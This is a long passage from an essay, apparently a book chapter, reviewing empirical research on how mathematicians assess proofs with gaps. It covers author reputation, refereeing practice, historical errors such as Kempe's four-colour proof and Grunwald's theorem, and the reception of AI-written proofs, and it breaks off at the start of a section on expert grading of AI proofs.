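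The participants rated how well each of 20 adjectives described this proof. Inglis and Aberdein combined 16 of the adjectives into scores for aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility, and found that opinions varied widely on all four. The precision score, which is the most relevant to gaps, came from the words "careful", "meticulous", "precise" and "rigorous". A cluster analysis sorted participants with similar ratings into three groups. One group, of 51 people, gave the proof a high average score for precision, while the other two, with 61 people in total, gave it low ones. Neither research area nor career stage reliably predicted the ratings, although only about one in six participants was an applied mathematician or statistician. In the larger study of the calculus argument, by contrast, applied mathematicians were more lenient.

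A low score for precision doesn't mean the reader thought the proof was invalid. But if experts disagree about how rigorous a celebrated proof is, it's not surprising that they disagree about whether a rougher one is rigorous enough.

In another comparative-judgement study, *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) asked 38 mathematicians to assess how well several proofs of the same proposition explained it, and found extremely high agreement. Explanatory value and precision are different qualities, so this result and the one on precision could both be right, even though they seem to conflict. The method may also matter, because comparisons record only the order of the proofs, while ratings of a single proof also depend on how each person uses the scale. A harsh rater and a generous one can give the same proof very different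 marks and still put a set of proofs in the same order. Harsh or generous marking can't fully explain Inglis and Aberdein's results, though, because one of their groups rated the proof low for aesthetics but high for utility.

Mathematicians might largely agree about which of two arguments leaves out more, but disagree about how much an author may leave out before the argument stops being a proof. If so, they would agree that carefully written textbook proofs are valid, since these meet any reasonable standard, and disagree about borderline arguments, such as the five-line proof and the logarithm argument. Researchers could test this by asking mathematicians which proof in a pair is more complete, and then whether each one is valid or invalid.

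### Asking for more detail

*Rigour and proof* offers a philosophical version of this idea. Students begin with proofs that spell out almost everything and gradually move to ones that leave out more. At each stage they can check a doubtful step by proving it in the more detailed way they learned earlier. An inference can therefore be valid at the level of detail used in a research article but not at the level used in a first-year course. There is no natural point at which a proof becomes too condensed to be acceptable. So if one expert finds a lemma in a new paper rigorous and another finds it too sketchy, there may be no fact that makes one of them definitely right.

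In practice, the sceptical reader can ask for more detail. Each doubtful step becomes several smaller ones, and the reader can ask again about any that are still unclear. If both sides argue in good faith, they should either reach steps they both accept or find a mistake, usually long before they need a formal derivation. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture is an extreme example. His three papers, from 2002 and 2003, total about 70 pages. Teams of mathematicians took three years to verify them, corresponding with Perelman as they worked. A later textbook version for graduate students has 521 pages.

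This helps explain how mathematicians can be good at resolving disputes and still give different verdicts in a survey. In a survey they judge the text as it stands, while in a discussion they can produce a longer text that both sides accept. If the two sides at Loughborough had worked through the logarithm argument together, they could probably have agreed on a version with definitions, a proper treatment of y and an estimate for the integrals. They might still have disagreed about whether the original seven lines were a proof, but they would have had little reason to keep arguing about it.

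Any reader, strict or lenient, can also tell a gap from a false step by asking for detail, because nobody can give a correct reason for a false step. A lenient reader who never asks may accept both. Accepting a step without asking is fairly harmless when somebody can supply the missing reasons, but a reader who has only the text must judge how likely that is, perhaps partly from what they know about the author.

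## How the author's identity changes the verdict

Six of the eight mathematicians who thought aloud for Weber said afterwards that they would check a student's proof differently from a mathematician's, and in general they would expect the student to justify more. Four said they would be more likely to assume a doubtful step was wrong if a student had written it.

The author's identity matters partly because it affects what the author may take for granted. Mathematician G pointed out that a mathematician can assume more than a student can, because a class narrowly defines what its members may use to prove the next problem. The mathematicians had already had difficulty deciding what the author could assume in the five-line proof. But the four who were more willing to reject a student's doubtful step were judging whether a good reason for the step exists at all.

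Mathematician A said that the steps in a proof from a journal or a mathematician friend were probably correct, and that A would work hard to justify every one. A would be less inclined to work through the odd parts of a student's proof. Mathematician F usually assumes that something strange in a student's proof is nonsense, but looks deeper when a mathematician wrote it. F wasn't sure this was fair, but said that giving every student the same benefit of the doubt would mean never finishing the grading.

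So A and F would put more work into a colleague's proof than into a student's. The extra work would go into finding a reason for the step, which is filling a gap rather than checking more strictly. They would give the student less help and reject the student's proof sooner.

### Why a colleague's odd step is worth the effort

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this can be sensible. Suppose a reader gets stuck at one in five correct steps and at every incorrect step. If 980 of a colleague's 1,000 steps are correct, the reader gets stuck at 196 correct steps and 20 incorrect ones, so a step where the reader gets stuck has a 91 per cent chance of being correct. If only 600 of a student's 1,000 steps are correct, the reader gets stuck at 120 correct steps and 400 incorrect ones, and the chance falls to 23 per cent.

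When a step by the colleague and a step by the student are equally puzzling, the colleague's record is a good reason to keep looking for an explanation, while it may make sense to stop looking for the student's. The colleague's record is a much weaker reason to accept a step after the search has failed. A reader who accepted all 216 of the colleague's puzzling steps would also accept the 20 incorrect ones.

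Mathematician A admitted that, in an unfamiliar field, A would be inclined to believe a printed proof and, on reaching a step that made no sense, to decide that it was probably true. A would work through a proof in algebraic combinatorics, A's own field, much more carefully. A therefore relies more on the source when A is less able to check the argument.

The think-aloud sessions partly fit these answers. Four participants got stuck in the proof about perfect numbers, which Weber had introduced as a mathematician's work, and none of them called it invalid. But all eight participants rejected the prime argument, which Weber had introduced in the same way, so the supposed author's standing did not lead them to accept a step they could see was false. The student arguments were also much easier than the others, so the sessions can't separate the effect of the author from the effect of the mathematics.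 To separate them, researchers have to show people the same argument attributed to different authors.

### Adding a famous name

*The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2009) reports three online experiments on whether naming an argument's author changes how persuasive people find it. The first included 190 research-active mathematicians at Australian and British universities and 194 undergraduates at three highly ranked British universities. Each person read three arguments and rated how persuaded they were by each on a slider from 0 to 100 per cent. For each argument, the website randomly either named the author or left the name out.

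The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers gave an argument for the conjecture that the decimal expansion of π somewhere contains a million sevens in a row. He reasoned that the digits of π seem to behave like random digits, and a random sequence would eventually contain such a run. He did not present this as a proof.

Another was a picture by J. E. Littlewood, a leading British analyst of the twentieth century. The theorem says that if a continuous, increasing function f turns numbers between 0 and 1 into numbers between 0 and 1, then applying f repeatedly to any such number gives values that either stay the same or approach a number that f leaves unchanged. Littlewood wrote that the picture was the only proof needed. A proof in words can start with a number x for which f(x) is at least x. Because f is increasing, f(f(x)) is at least f(x), and so on, so the values never go down. They also never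 exceed 1, so they approach a limit, which f leaves unchanged because it is continuous. If f(x) is less than x, the values go down instead and the same reasoning works.

The remaining argument was an ordinary textbook proof by induction that the nth prime is at most 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ⁻¹. In the second experiment, with 71 mathematicians in the United States, the researchers replaced this proof with George Pólya's more complicated proof of an inequality between two areas. The third experiment, with 214 mathematicians, used the original three arguments again. The table gives the mathematicians' average ratings, first without the author's name and then with it.

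| Argument and source | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits of π (Gowers) | 35.8 → 45.9 | 27.8 → 40.0 | 24.2 → 35.8 |
| Picture (Littlewood) | 36.1 → 53.4 | 39.8 → 63.5 | 36.2 → 47.6 |
| Induction proof (textbook) | 82.2 → 80.3 | not used | 90.4 → 83.9 |
| Area proof (Pólya) | not used | 78.7 → 78.7 | not used |

Gowers's name raised the mathematicians' ratings by 10 to 12 points and Littlewood's by 11 to 24. These effects were statistically significant in all three experiments. Naming the source did not significantly change the ratings of either formal proof.

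The researchers ran the third experiment because a famous name might have changed how people understood the question. One participant had rated Gowers's argument as if refereeing it for a journal, and another had rated how surprised they would be if the claim were false. This time the researchers asked people how far they were persuaded that the claim was true, given only the information in the argument, and the names still made a difference.

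To explain these results, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos suggest that an author's authority matters only when a reader is still uncertain after reading the argument. The induction proof left little doubt for the author's name to resolve. The picture left much of the argument for the reader to fill in, and mathematicians who commented on it often discussed how easily they could turn it into a proof. One participant said of Gowers's argument that a reputable mathematician would presumably mention any evidence against the claim.

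The undergraduates' reactions to the picture fit this explanation. Their ratings were lower with Littlewood's name (34.3) than without it (40.8), but the difference was not significant. Thirteen of the 36 students who left comments said that a picture is not a proof, compared with 2 of the 35 mathematicians. Students who had already ruled out pictures had no doubts that Littlewood's reputation could settle. The mathematicians were more open to the argument, so its author could influence them more.

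An author's name may still affect how mathematicians rate a formal proof. Only 60 people rated Pólya's proof, so his name could have raised or lowered the average by up to about 16 points without the experiment detecting it. The textbook comparisons involved more people, and both averages were slightly lower when the source was named, so naming a textbook is unlikely to raise ratings much. But a famous mathematician's name could have a different effect, and ratings that start above 80 have little room to rise. The researchers expect an author's name to matter for proofs that are very hard or that people read in a hurry, but they did not test either case.

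The experiments also didn't include an argument with a false step, and no participant had to judge an argument valid or invalid. They show that an author's name can make mathematicians more confident in an argument that leaves a lot out, but not that it can make them accept a mistake.

### The same proof from a colleague and from a student

Marking is the only setting where researchers have asked mathematicians to judge the same incomplete proof twice, each time with a different author. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) interviewed nine research-active mathematicians at a university in the eastern United States for *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*. The researchers wrote a complete and a shortened proof of each of three elementary theorems. The omissions were small, and every participant could follow the shortened versions.

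According to one theorem, if n² + 1 is a prime greater than 5, then the last digit of n is 0, 4 or 6. Since n² + 1 must be odd, n is even. If n ended in 2 or 8, n² would end in 4 and n² + 1 would end in 5, so it would be divisible by 5 and not prime.

The interviewer first said that a colleague had presented the shortened proofs in a lecture, and asked whether they were correct and suitable for teaching. The mathematicians generally thought they were good. One said she had read assuming the proof would be correct, and that if it had contained an error, she would have wondered whether a student had copied it down wrongly. Five said explicitly that the gaps were not much of a problem, and one of them approved of the gaps because they would make students think about why a step works.

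The interviewer then said that a student had written the same text and asked for a mark out of 10. Most of the mathematicians became more critical and paid more attention to missing details. One summed up the double standard with something she sometimes tells her students: "I can do that, but you can't."

Some of the mathematicians also judged student proofs differently depending on the course and setting. One would accept a shortened proof from a student in real analysis but would find it less convincing from one in an introductory proof course. Three said they would be more lenient on exams than on homework, because students have less time. One, however, said the gap between "n² is even" and "n is even" did not bother her at all, because nobody would write the rest of the proof without understanding that step.

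This study is weaker evidence than the experiments with famous names. Everyone saw the colleague's version first, and the interviewer then asked directly whether the change of author made a difference, which invites people to find one. The task also changed from commenting on a lecture to giving a mark. A lecturer may leave a gap for the class to fill, but a student is supposed to show they can fill it. A mathematician could therefore be equally sure that both had good reasons, and still take marks off the student for not writing them down.

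Marking a student's proof partly means judging what the student was thinking. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, Moore (2016) asked four professors to score six proofs by undergraduates in discrete mathematics or geometry. In a second interview, the professors reconsidered three of these after reading each other's marks and comments, and scored a seventh. Their scores differed by at least 3 points out of 10 for five of the seven proofs.

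The professors largely agreed about what makes a proof good, putting most weight on correct logic, clarity, fluency and evidence that the student understood the proof. They paid different amounts of attention to notation, layout and grammar, but all gave these little weight, so they probably explain little of the gap between their scores. Moore emphasises two harder judgements: how serious an error was, and what thinking led the student to make it.

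A professor who credits the student with knowing Euclid's lemma could give the five-line proof a very different mark from one who suspects a false belief about divisors. The professors in Moore's study all knew they were marking students' work, so the study doesn't measure the effect of changing the author. It does suggest that readers who know the same facts about an author can still disagree about what the author was thinking.

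### Whether the author should count

Many mathematicians would say that the author's identity ought not to matter. *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* observes that mathematicians seem to treat a proof as independent of its author, and *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) expresses the same ideal by pointing out that Euclid's wisdom is not what makes his lemma true. Easwaran's transferable proofs, which an expert can check without trusting the author, fit this ideal.

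Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) argue that, in practice, some mathematicians sometimes become highly confident of a result because of an authority, and sometimes remain less than fully convinced by a proof they have read. The education researcher Gila Hanna claimed in 1983 that an expert author's reputation does more than a rigorous proof to get a theorem accepted. In 2007, she wrote that the validity of a conclusion comes from the proof and not from any outside authority. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos point out that these claims are compatible, because believing a theorem on somebody's word is different from finding an argument convincing because of who wrote it.

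Mathematicians have good reason to consider who wrote a proof when they judge whether a theorem is likely to be true, or whether a puzzling line deserves another hour. Track records are informative, and nobody has time to check everything. A mathematician who ignored track records would waste a lot of effort on bad proofs or give up too early on good ones.

An author's reputation is much weaker evidence when the question is whether the text proves the theorem, because it applies to the whole paper and doesn't show whether any particular line is correct. People who trusted Voevodsky's 1992–93 paper were right about its main results but wrong about the lemma. Trust can also lead readers to miss the errors that checking is meant to catch. Readers who all make the same allowance for a good author are not judging independently, which is why De Toffoli warned against simply counting them.

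Readers who dismiss odd steps by unknown authors will also reject some correct ones, and a student or an outsider may have no chance to explain. The fairest compromise is probably to let the author's identity affect how long a reader looks for a justification, but to require one for every odd step, whoever wrote it. Mathematician A described doing roughly this with a friend's proof, but not with a printed proof in an unfamiliar field.

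### Proofs labelled as AI-written

An AI system is an unusual author for a reader who relies on track records. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) presents a thought experiment with two identical papers, one produced without any AI and the other entirely by AI. Since the mathematics is the same, any difference in how mathematicians treat the papers must come from what they know or believe about the papers' origins.

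No published experiment appears to have given mathematicians the same proof with a human label and an AI label and compared their verdicts. So there is no figure for how much an AI label changes a mathematician's judgement of validity, nor good evidence of whether it makes them more or less likely to accept a proof. The closest attempt, Olson and Schwartz's *An Analysis of AI Generated Proof and Student Proof Validation* (2025), surveyed students to investigate how knowing that ChatGPT had produced an argument affects their views of its validity, but the summary of the talk contains no results.

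Outside mathematics, *The human-authorship halo* (2025) compared judgements of literary style under correct and swapped authorship labels, using passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and by GPT-4. Both human and AI judges favoured text labelled as human-written. In one comparison, judges chose the AI versions 61.5 per cent of the time when those versions carried the human label. Repeating the experiment with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" produced a similar bias. But literary style leaves a lot of room for doubt, and Inglis and Mejia-Ramos would expect a label to have most influence in such cases. The effect could be much smaller for a short proof that a mathematician can check completely.

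Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who works with Lean, wrote of feeling "far less motivated to read the paper properly" when a language model had produced it. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) quotes his reason: a human author believes the text is true, whereas a language model's text is only meant to be plausible and will readily hide gaps in an argument. Buzzard's attitude is much like Mathematician F's attitude to students. He has less reason to expect that an odd step has a good explanation, and so less reason to look for one.

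A mathematician writing in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* would never trust a language model's proof that they could not verify themselves, but was willing to trust proof assistants. Not everyone makes that exception. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof, with a Lean version, that the Partition Principle does not imply the axiom of choice, settling a famous question in set theory. The set theorist Asaf Karagila, who had worked on related problems, wrote in *Blog posts from 2026* (2026) that they had not read the Lean proof and did not intend to. A month later, Karagila reported that most mathematicians they had talked to were in no particular hurry to read OpenAI's new papers.

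These statements come from a few people with strong opinions and mostly concern whether to read a proof at all. Someone reluctant to read a proof may still judge the argument fairly once they have read it. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer advises people who use AI in their own papers to do extra work: check the material adversarially, trace its sources, rewrite it in their own words and disclose any AI use that materially affects the mathematics.

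Disclosing how a proof was produced is slightly at odds with the ideal that a proof should stand alone. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) recommends that mathematicians judge a proof on its merits, however it came about, and that authors disclose how they produced it. Readers would then know that an AI system was involved and would have to keep this from affecting their verdict. The experiments with famous names suggest that they might manage this with a clear, short proof but find it harder with one that leaves them in doubt.

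Comparing mathematicians' reactions to AI proofs and human proofs would not isolate the effect of labelling a proof as AI-written, because the texts differ too. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports complaints that AI proofs are hard to interpret and dwell on trivial details. It also found that when AI proved Euclid's propositions, the earlier results cited in separate runs were nearly twice as similar to each other as to those Euclid cited. A fair test would randomly assign AI and human labels to identical texts, including some proofs with harmless gaps and some with false steps. If an AI label made readers less willing to fill gaps, they might reject more valid proofs and catch more false steps. If it only made them read less, they might miss the false steps as well.

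## Refereeing and the errors it lets through

A mathematician can reject the nine-line prime argument in a few minutes, but research papers are much harder to check. They often run to dozens of pages, and sometimes only about five people in the world can follow all the details. A journal editor usually asks just one expert, the referee, to check the proofs. The referee is anonymous but normally knows who wrote the paper.

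For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen interviewed 87 journal editors and eight people who worked for publishers, and collected about 100 referees' reports. The interviewees said they spent eight to ten hours refereeing a typical paper, though one thought 50 hours was not unusual and another had once done nothing else for about six weeks. Because refereeing takes so long, editors seldom ask for a second report. Greiffenhagen (2023) describes in a companion article how editors at the top journals first ask senior mathematicians for a quick opinion on whether the result is important, and send the paper to be checked only if that opinion is favorable. A rejection at that stage is therefore not evidence that the proof is wrong.

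### What referees read closely

Editors don't agree on how much a referee should check. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove sent a short questionnaire to 27 editors in 2009 and received 13 replies (*Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, 2010). Six editors thought a referee should check all the proofs in detail, and five thought checking some of them was enough. On average, they estimated that 52 per cent of referees check correctness well. These are a few people's guesses, but editors choose the referees and read their reports, so their low estimate is worth taking seriously.

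Many of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said they don't read a paper line by line. They look for the main structure, pass over steps they could carry out themselves, and concentrate on the ones they wouldn't know how to do. One said they might open a 70-page paper on a famous problem at page 37, because they had already thought about the problem and knew where the difficulty had to be. Another had carefully read the first part of a 34-page paper and then simply believed the second part because it was plausible. Referees slow down when a result seems too strong for the methods used, or when the author suddenly gives less detail.

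Mathematicians may describe their own reading inaccurately, as the dispute about skimming showed. But some of the reports support their descriptions, because the referees admitted that they had not checked everything.

Referees who focus on the steps most likely to fail use their time well, because experts often know where those steps are. But they give the least attention to plausible passages, so they can miss errors there. One interviewee pointed out that a mistake in a paper must be hidden from at least its author. A referee with the same training may find the same steps obvious and miss the mistake too.

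Referees also consider the author's record when deciding how closely to check a paper. Some check an established author's paper more closely when it is in an area new to the author, and some authors are known for sloppy papers. One editor said the system would break down if referees checked every paper as closely as they check a new PhD's. The American Mathematical Society began hiding authors' names from referees at two of its journals in 2022, but many interviewees thought hiding names was impractical because most papers are already online.

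Almost everyone Greiffenhagen interviewed said that the author is responsible for correctness. Geist and colleagues quote a mathematician who, when refereeing a 50-page paper by somebody famous, tends to believe it and considers any mistake the author's problem. Yet some junior mathematicians told one of Greiffenhagen's interviewees that they were waiting for a journal to accept their result before they dared to use it. If the author and the referee rely on each other, nobody may have checked a difficult step.

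### Gaps that go back to the author

Andersen interviewed eight mathematicians about refereeing to find out which gaps they accept. The mathematicians compared a paper's results with what they already knew, skipped the parts that seemed reasonable, and worked through those that looked surprising or suspicious. The interviews fit Easwaran's suggestion that a gap is acceptable if the relevant experts can see it and still find the proof convincing.

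If a referee gets stuck on a step, the author has to explain it, so gaps that an expert can't fill tend to disappear before publication. Gaps in straightforward passages remain, and a referee may even ask the author to leave out more there. Refereeing is least reliable when the author skipped a step without working it out and the referee found it plausible enough to skip too. Such a gap can reach print without anybody having worked through the missing steps, or "traversed" it, in Fallis's terms.

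Greiffenhagen found that referees rarely identify a mistake that destroys a proof. More often, they write that they can't follow a step, and they may not know whether the fault is the author's or their own. One referee objected to a proof in the first round, but in the second wondered why, because the proof now seemed straightforward. In other cases, the author fills the gap but has to change so much of the paper that new problems appear.

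An ordinary question exposed a serious flaw in Wiles's proof. Nick Katz, one of the referees, often emailed Wiles questions, and Wiles answered them easily until one turned out to have no answer. Wiles needed to bound the size of a certain group, and the construction meant to do this, called an Euler system, was incomplete. Katz had already heard Wiles lecture on the proof without noticing the problem.

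Some disagreements are never clearly resolved. One interviewee and a colleague spent several weeks on a paper they both thought was wrong, but they couldn't find a mistake. An editor who had received no replies about another paper learned at a party that the specialists doubted the result but hadn't found an error either. The best-known dispute is over Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of three numbers a, b and c with a + b = c. Mochizuki posted his papers in 2012. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix argued in 2018 that one step had a gap no small change could repair, and Mochizuki rejected their objection. A journal whose chief editor was Mochizuki published the papers in 2021.

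Most papers have only one referee, which makes it hard to measure how often referees agree, so Geist and colleagues looked at conferences, where each paper has several. They used kappa, which is 0 when referees agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.78 for a mathematics conference and between 0.20 and 0.56 for seven theoretical computer science conferences, compared with an average of 0.13 for two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences. But the referees were deciding whether to accept papers, and computer science conferences allow them to submit a report without having checked the proofs, so much of their agreement could have been about which results were interesting.

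### Relying on the published literature

Many mathematicians will use a published theorem without checking its proof. The 92 per cent figure for skimming comes from Weber and Mejia-Ramos's 2014 survey of 118 mathematicians at top American departments. In the same survey, 72 per cent agreed that it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof was correct because an academic journal had published it, while 12 per cent disagreed. And 83 per cent said it was not uncommon for them to be very confident in a proof in a respected journal because they trusted its author.

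The researchers also asked 54 mathematicians with refereeing experience how they referee. Large majorities said they skim the proof and that they check its validity, but the respondents differed over whether they check every detail. Asked whether trust in the author often makes them very confident that a proof is correct, 39 per cent agreed and 41 per cent disagreed. Forty-three per cent said that when they are unsure about a statement, they often test it on one or more carefully chosen examples and then read on, much as some of Weber's participants did while thinking aloud.

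If a referee approved a difficult passage because of the author's reputation, the journal's acceptance adds little evidence beyond that reputation. A reader who trusts both the author and the journal may then be counting the same evidence twice. Readers can't tell when this has happened, because they don't see the referee's report.

More than half of the people in that survey had never refereed a paper, so Dreher and Heinze (2018), in *Mathematicians' Criteria for Accepting Theorems and Proofs*, questioned a more senior group. Their 243 participants had attended workshops at Oberwolfach, a prestigious research institute in Germany, and at least 114 were full professors. Each person rated, from 1 to 6, how far they agreed that they would assume a theorem was valid under various conditions. The conditions covered four kinds of evidence:

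- they had verified the proof step by step
- they had checked it partly, for example by making sure that the main ideas were correct
- a refereed journal had published it
- enough other mathematicians had checked it.

The participants agreed strongly with the first condition and moderately with the others, and their average agreement was lowest for journals. The strong agreement means only that they would accept a theorem if they had checked its proof step by step, not that they usually check proofs this way.

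Full professors relied less than postdocs on journals (by about three quarters of a standard deviation) and on other mathematicians' checks of the proof (by about half a standard deviation). The two groups didn't differ significantly in how they rated their own checking. Dreher and Heinze suggest that professors trust journals less because they have seen how refereeing works. People who had never refereed did trust journals more than those who had refereed at least three times, but only seven participants had never refereed, and they may have differed in other ways.

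The researchers also grouped participants with similar answers. A minority rejected every kind of evidence except their own step-by-step checking. The rest split almost equally between those who relied more on partial checking and those who relied more on journals. Professors were more common in the partial-checking group, and postdocs in the journal group. So even mathematicians who are more sceptical of journals often accept theorems without a full check, but they prefer to judge the main ideas for themselves.

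### How often published proofs fail

The best-known estimate of errors in mathematics is that half of all printed papers are flawed. Philip Davis reported it in 1972, attributing it to a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* who had said it somewhat in jest. Maurice Lecat had published more solid evidence in 1935, a list of about 500 errors by 330 mathematicians, but calculating an error rate from it would require knowing how many proofs he examined.

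Joseph Grcar counted published corrections in different disciplines and found in 2013 that mathematics papers were not significantly less likely to be corrected than papers in other fields. But corrections show only the errors that somebody noticed and thought worth correcting, and the share of errors that this covers may vary between disciplines. The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson wrote in 2008 that he often found mistakes in journal articles and thought most papers were not really refereed. Most of Greiffenhagen's interviewees thought that serious mistakes were rare. These opinions conflict less than they seem to, because a paper can contain small mistakes without any serious ones.

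Nobody appears to have taken a random sample of published proofs, checked every step, and counted how many failed and how many of the theorems were still true. The common belief that a theorem is usually true even when its proof fails may well be right, but the evidence is mostly experience and famous cases. Famous cases probably give too favourable a picture, because mathematicians work hardest to repair proofs of theorems they care about.

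Frans and Kosolosky (2014) explain in *Mathematical Proofs in Practice* that philosophers have linked the view that mathematics is infallible to a focus on finished mathematics, and the view that it is fallible to a focus on mathematics in the making. But a published proof can look finished for years before anyone discovers that it is wrong.

### Kempe and the four colours

In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. The proof stood for eleven years. Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and took the smallest. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours, so he chose one, P, and shrank it to a point. The resulting map is smaller, so four colours are enough for it. He then had to put P back and find a colour for it.

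P is easy to colour if its neighbours use at most three colours. If they use all four, Kempe recoloured part of the map. For example, he could take a red neighbour and every red or yellow country connected to it through only red and yellow countries. Swapping the two colours throughout this patch gives another correct colouring. If the patch doesn't include a yellow neighbour of P, the swap turns the red neighbour yellow and may leave red available for P.

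In the hardest case, P's five neighbours are, in order, red, blue, yellow, blue and green. Kempe argued as follows:

1. If a chain of red and yellow countries doesn't join the red neighbour to the yellow one, a swap frees red. So suppose that it does.
2. Together with P, this chain forms a ring that separates the first blue neighbour from the green one. So swapping blue and green around the first blue neighbour turns it green without changing the green neighbour.
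3. In the same way, either a swap frees a colour or a chain of yellow and green countries separates the second blue neighbour from the red one. Then swapping blue and red around the second blue neighbour turns it red without changing the red neighbour.
4. After both swaps, no neighbour of P is blue, so P can be blue.

Either swap works on its own, but they may not work together. The two rings can cross at a yellow country, so the first swap may turn a green country in the second ring blue. The second swap can then spread through this opening in the ring and turn the red neighbour blue.

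Percy Heawood pointed this out in 1890 and gave a map on which the method fails. Four colours are enough for Heawood's map, so it refutes Kempe's argument but not the theorem. Heawood used the sound part of the argument to prove that five colours are always enough. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, using a computer and a much more elaborate version of Kempe's approach.

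Kempe's mistake is easy to miss when reading line by line, because each swap is justified when considered on its own. To catch it, the reader has to ask whether the reason for the second swap still holds after the first. The mistake is a false step rather than a gap. The theorem is true, but proving it took another 86 years.

### A false theorem with two published proofs

Wilhelm Grunwald published a theorem in algebraic number theory in 1933, and George Whaples published another proof of it in 1942. Both proofs were wrong, and so was the theorem. A closely related claim about whole numbers shows the problem. It says that if a number is an nth power modulo every prime, with finitely many exceptions, then it is an nth power. (Two numbers are equal modulo p if they leave the same remainder on division by p.)

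The claim fails for 16 and eighth powers. No whole number or fraction has eighth power 16, because the positive real number that does is √2. But 16 is an eighth power modulo every odd prime p. If x² equals 2 or −2 modulo p, then x⁸ = 16. If i² = −1 modulo p, then

(1 + i)² = 2i, (1 + i)⁴ = −4, (1 + i)⁸ = 16.

At least one of these cases always applies. Modulo a prime, the product of two non-squares is a square, so if neither 2 nor −2 is a square, then their product, −4, is. Dividing by 2² shows that −1 is a square too.

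Shianghao Wang found the error in 1948, when Emil Artin's seminar at Princeton was studying the theorem. John Tate, then a student there, recalled that Wang came to Artin's office with a counterexample to a lemma used in the proof, and an hour or two later had a counterexample to the theorem itself. The students had already heard one of the proofs in the seminar and noticed nothing wrong. Wang then proved a corrected theorem that accounts for the exceptions.

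Before 1948, a cautious reader had good reasons to trust Grunwald's theorem. It was well known, it had two published proofs, and an expert audience had heard one of them. A second proof adds support when its author might have got stuck if the theorem were false, but this one contained an error that nobody had noticed. Checking a few examples would probably not have revealed the problem either, because the exceptions are rare. For whole numbers, they arise only when n is a multiple of 8.

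### The Jacobian conjecture

Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the problem behind the Jacobian conjecture in 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn n complex numbers into n complex numbers. The Jacobian determinant of such a map, calculated from its partial derivatives, measures how the map stretches space near each point. If it is never zero, the map can be reversed near each point. The conjecture says that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, polynomials can also reverse the whole map.

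For example, the map that takes (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1, and the map that takes (u, v) to (u − v², v) reverses it. The hard part is getting from reversing a map near each point to reversing it everywhere. The map that takes (x, y) to (eˣ, ye⁻ˣ) also has determinant 1, but x and x + 2πi give the same result, so no map can reverse it everywhere. It isn't a polynomial map, so it doesn't refute the conjecture, but it is useful for testing proposed proofs. Any proof that would work equally well for this map must contain a mistake.

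Wolfgang Engel published a proof of the Jacobian conjecture for two variables in 1955, and Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner published further proofs over the next few years. Other mathematicians later found errors in all of them. The conjecture remained open until July 2026, when AI found a counterexample.

A counterexample like this is much easier to check than a long proof. A polynomial map that never sends two points to the same place always has a polynomial inverse, so any counterexample must send two different points to the same place. A sceptical reader can calculate the determinant to confirm that it is a nonzero constant, then put the two points into the formulas to confirm that they give the same result.

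A counterexample with n variables also gives one with any larger number, since the extra variables can be left unchanged, but it doesn't settle the conjecture for fewer variables. The conclusion of a two-variable proof like Engel's may therefore still be true. No proof of the full conjecture could have been repaired, but readers who found the errors before 2026 had no way to know this, because an error in a proof doesn't show whether the conjecture is true.

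### What catches errors later

Mathematicians often discover mistakes when they use a result rather than when they referee it. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees was watching a doctoral student explain a result at the blackboard, and knew enough about the subject to see that it couldn't be true before anyone had found the faulty step. The student's calculations were correct but relied on a published paper that contained a mistake.

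Authors also find many of their own errors, because they keep working with the results. One interviewee found a serious mistake in their own paper after the journal *Inventiones Mathematicae* had accepted it. The referee had missed the mistake, and the interviewee withdrew the paper at the last stage before printing. The theorem was true, and somebody else proved it two years later.

Before using a result whose proof they haven't checked themselves, many mathematicians want several experts to have checked it. Andersen, Andersen and Kragh Sørensen (2021), in *The Role of Testimony in Mathematics*, argue that this is reasonable because each expert who finds no error makes a serious one less likely. Additional experts help more when they read the proof in different ways. If five experts check a proof independently and each has an even chance of noticing a particular error, the chance that all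 of them miss it is 1 in 32. But if they all skip the passage containing the error because it looks routine, five experts are no more likely to find it than one.

A new proof by a different method or an application in another field can help expose errors because it makes people look at the theorem differently. But applications test the conclusion more than the proof, so a true theorem with a faulty proof can pass every such test. This may be why the mistake in Voevodsky's paper lasted so long.

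The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, and its rules allow for the limits of refereeing. A solution must appear in a refereed journal, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. The delay is useful only because many experts will study a solution to a famous problem. Few papers get that much attention. A mistake in a paper that nobody uses can go unnoticed indefinitely, and someone may later rely on the theorem without reading the proof.

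## Experts grading AI-written proofs

On 4 and 5 June 2026, mathematicians met at Harvard to referee proofs that AI systems had written. At least two referees read each proof, whereas most journal articles have one. The organisers also published the referees' reports, which journals keep private. The meeting was part of First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems that humans have solved but whose solutions are not yet published. Its three batches of problems, all from 2026, provide the best evidence so far of how experts judge AI-written research proofs and where those proofs have gaps.

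### Judging by discussion

In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published a first batch of ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* and gave anyone about a week to try them with any AI system. Mathematicians then discussed the answers on a public forum, but neither the organisers nor any referees graded them.

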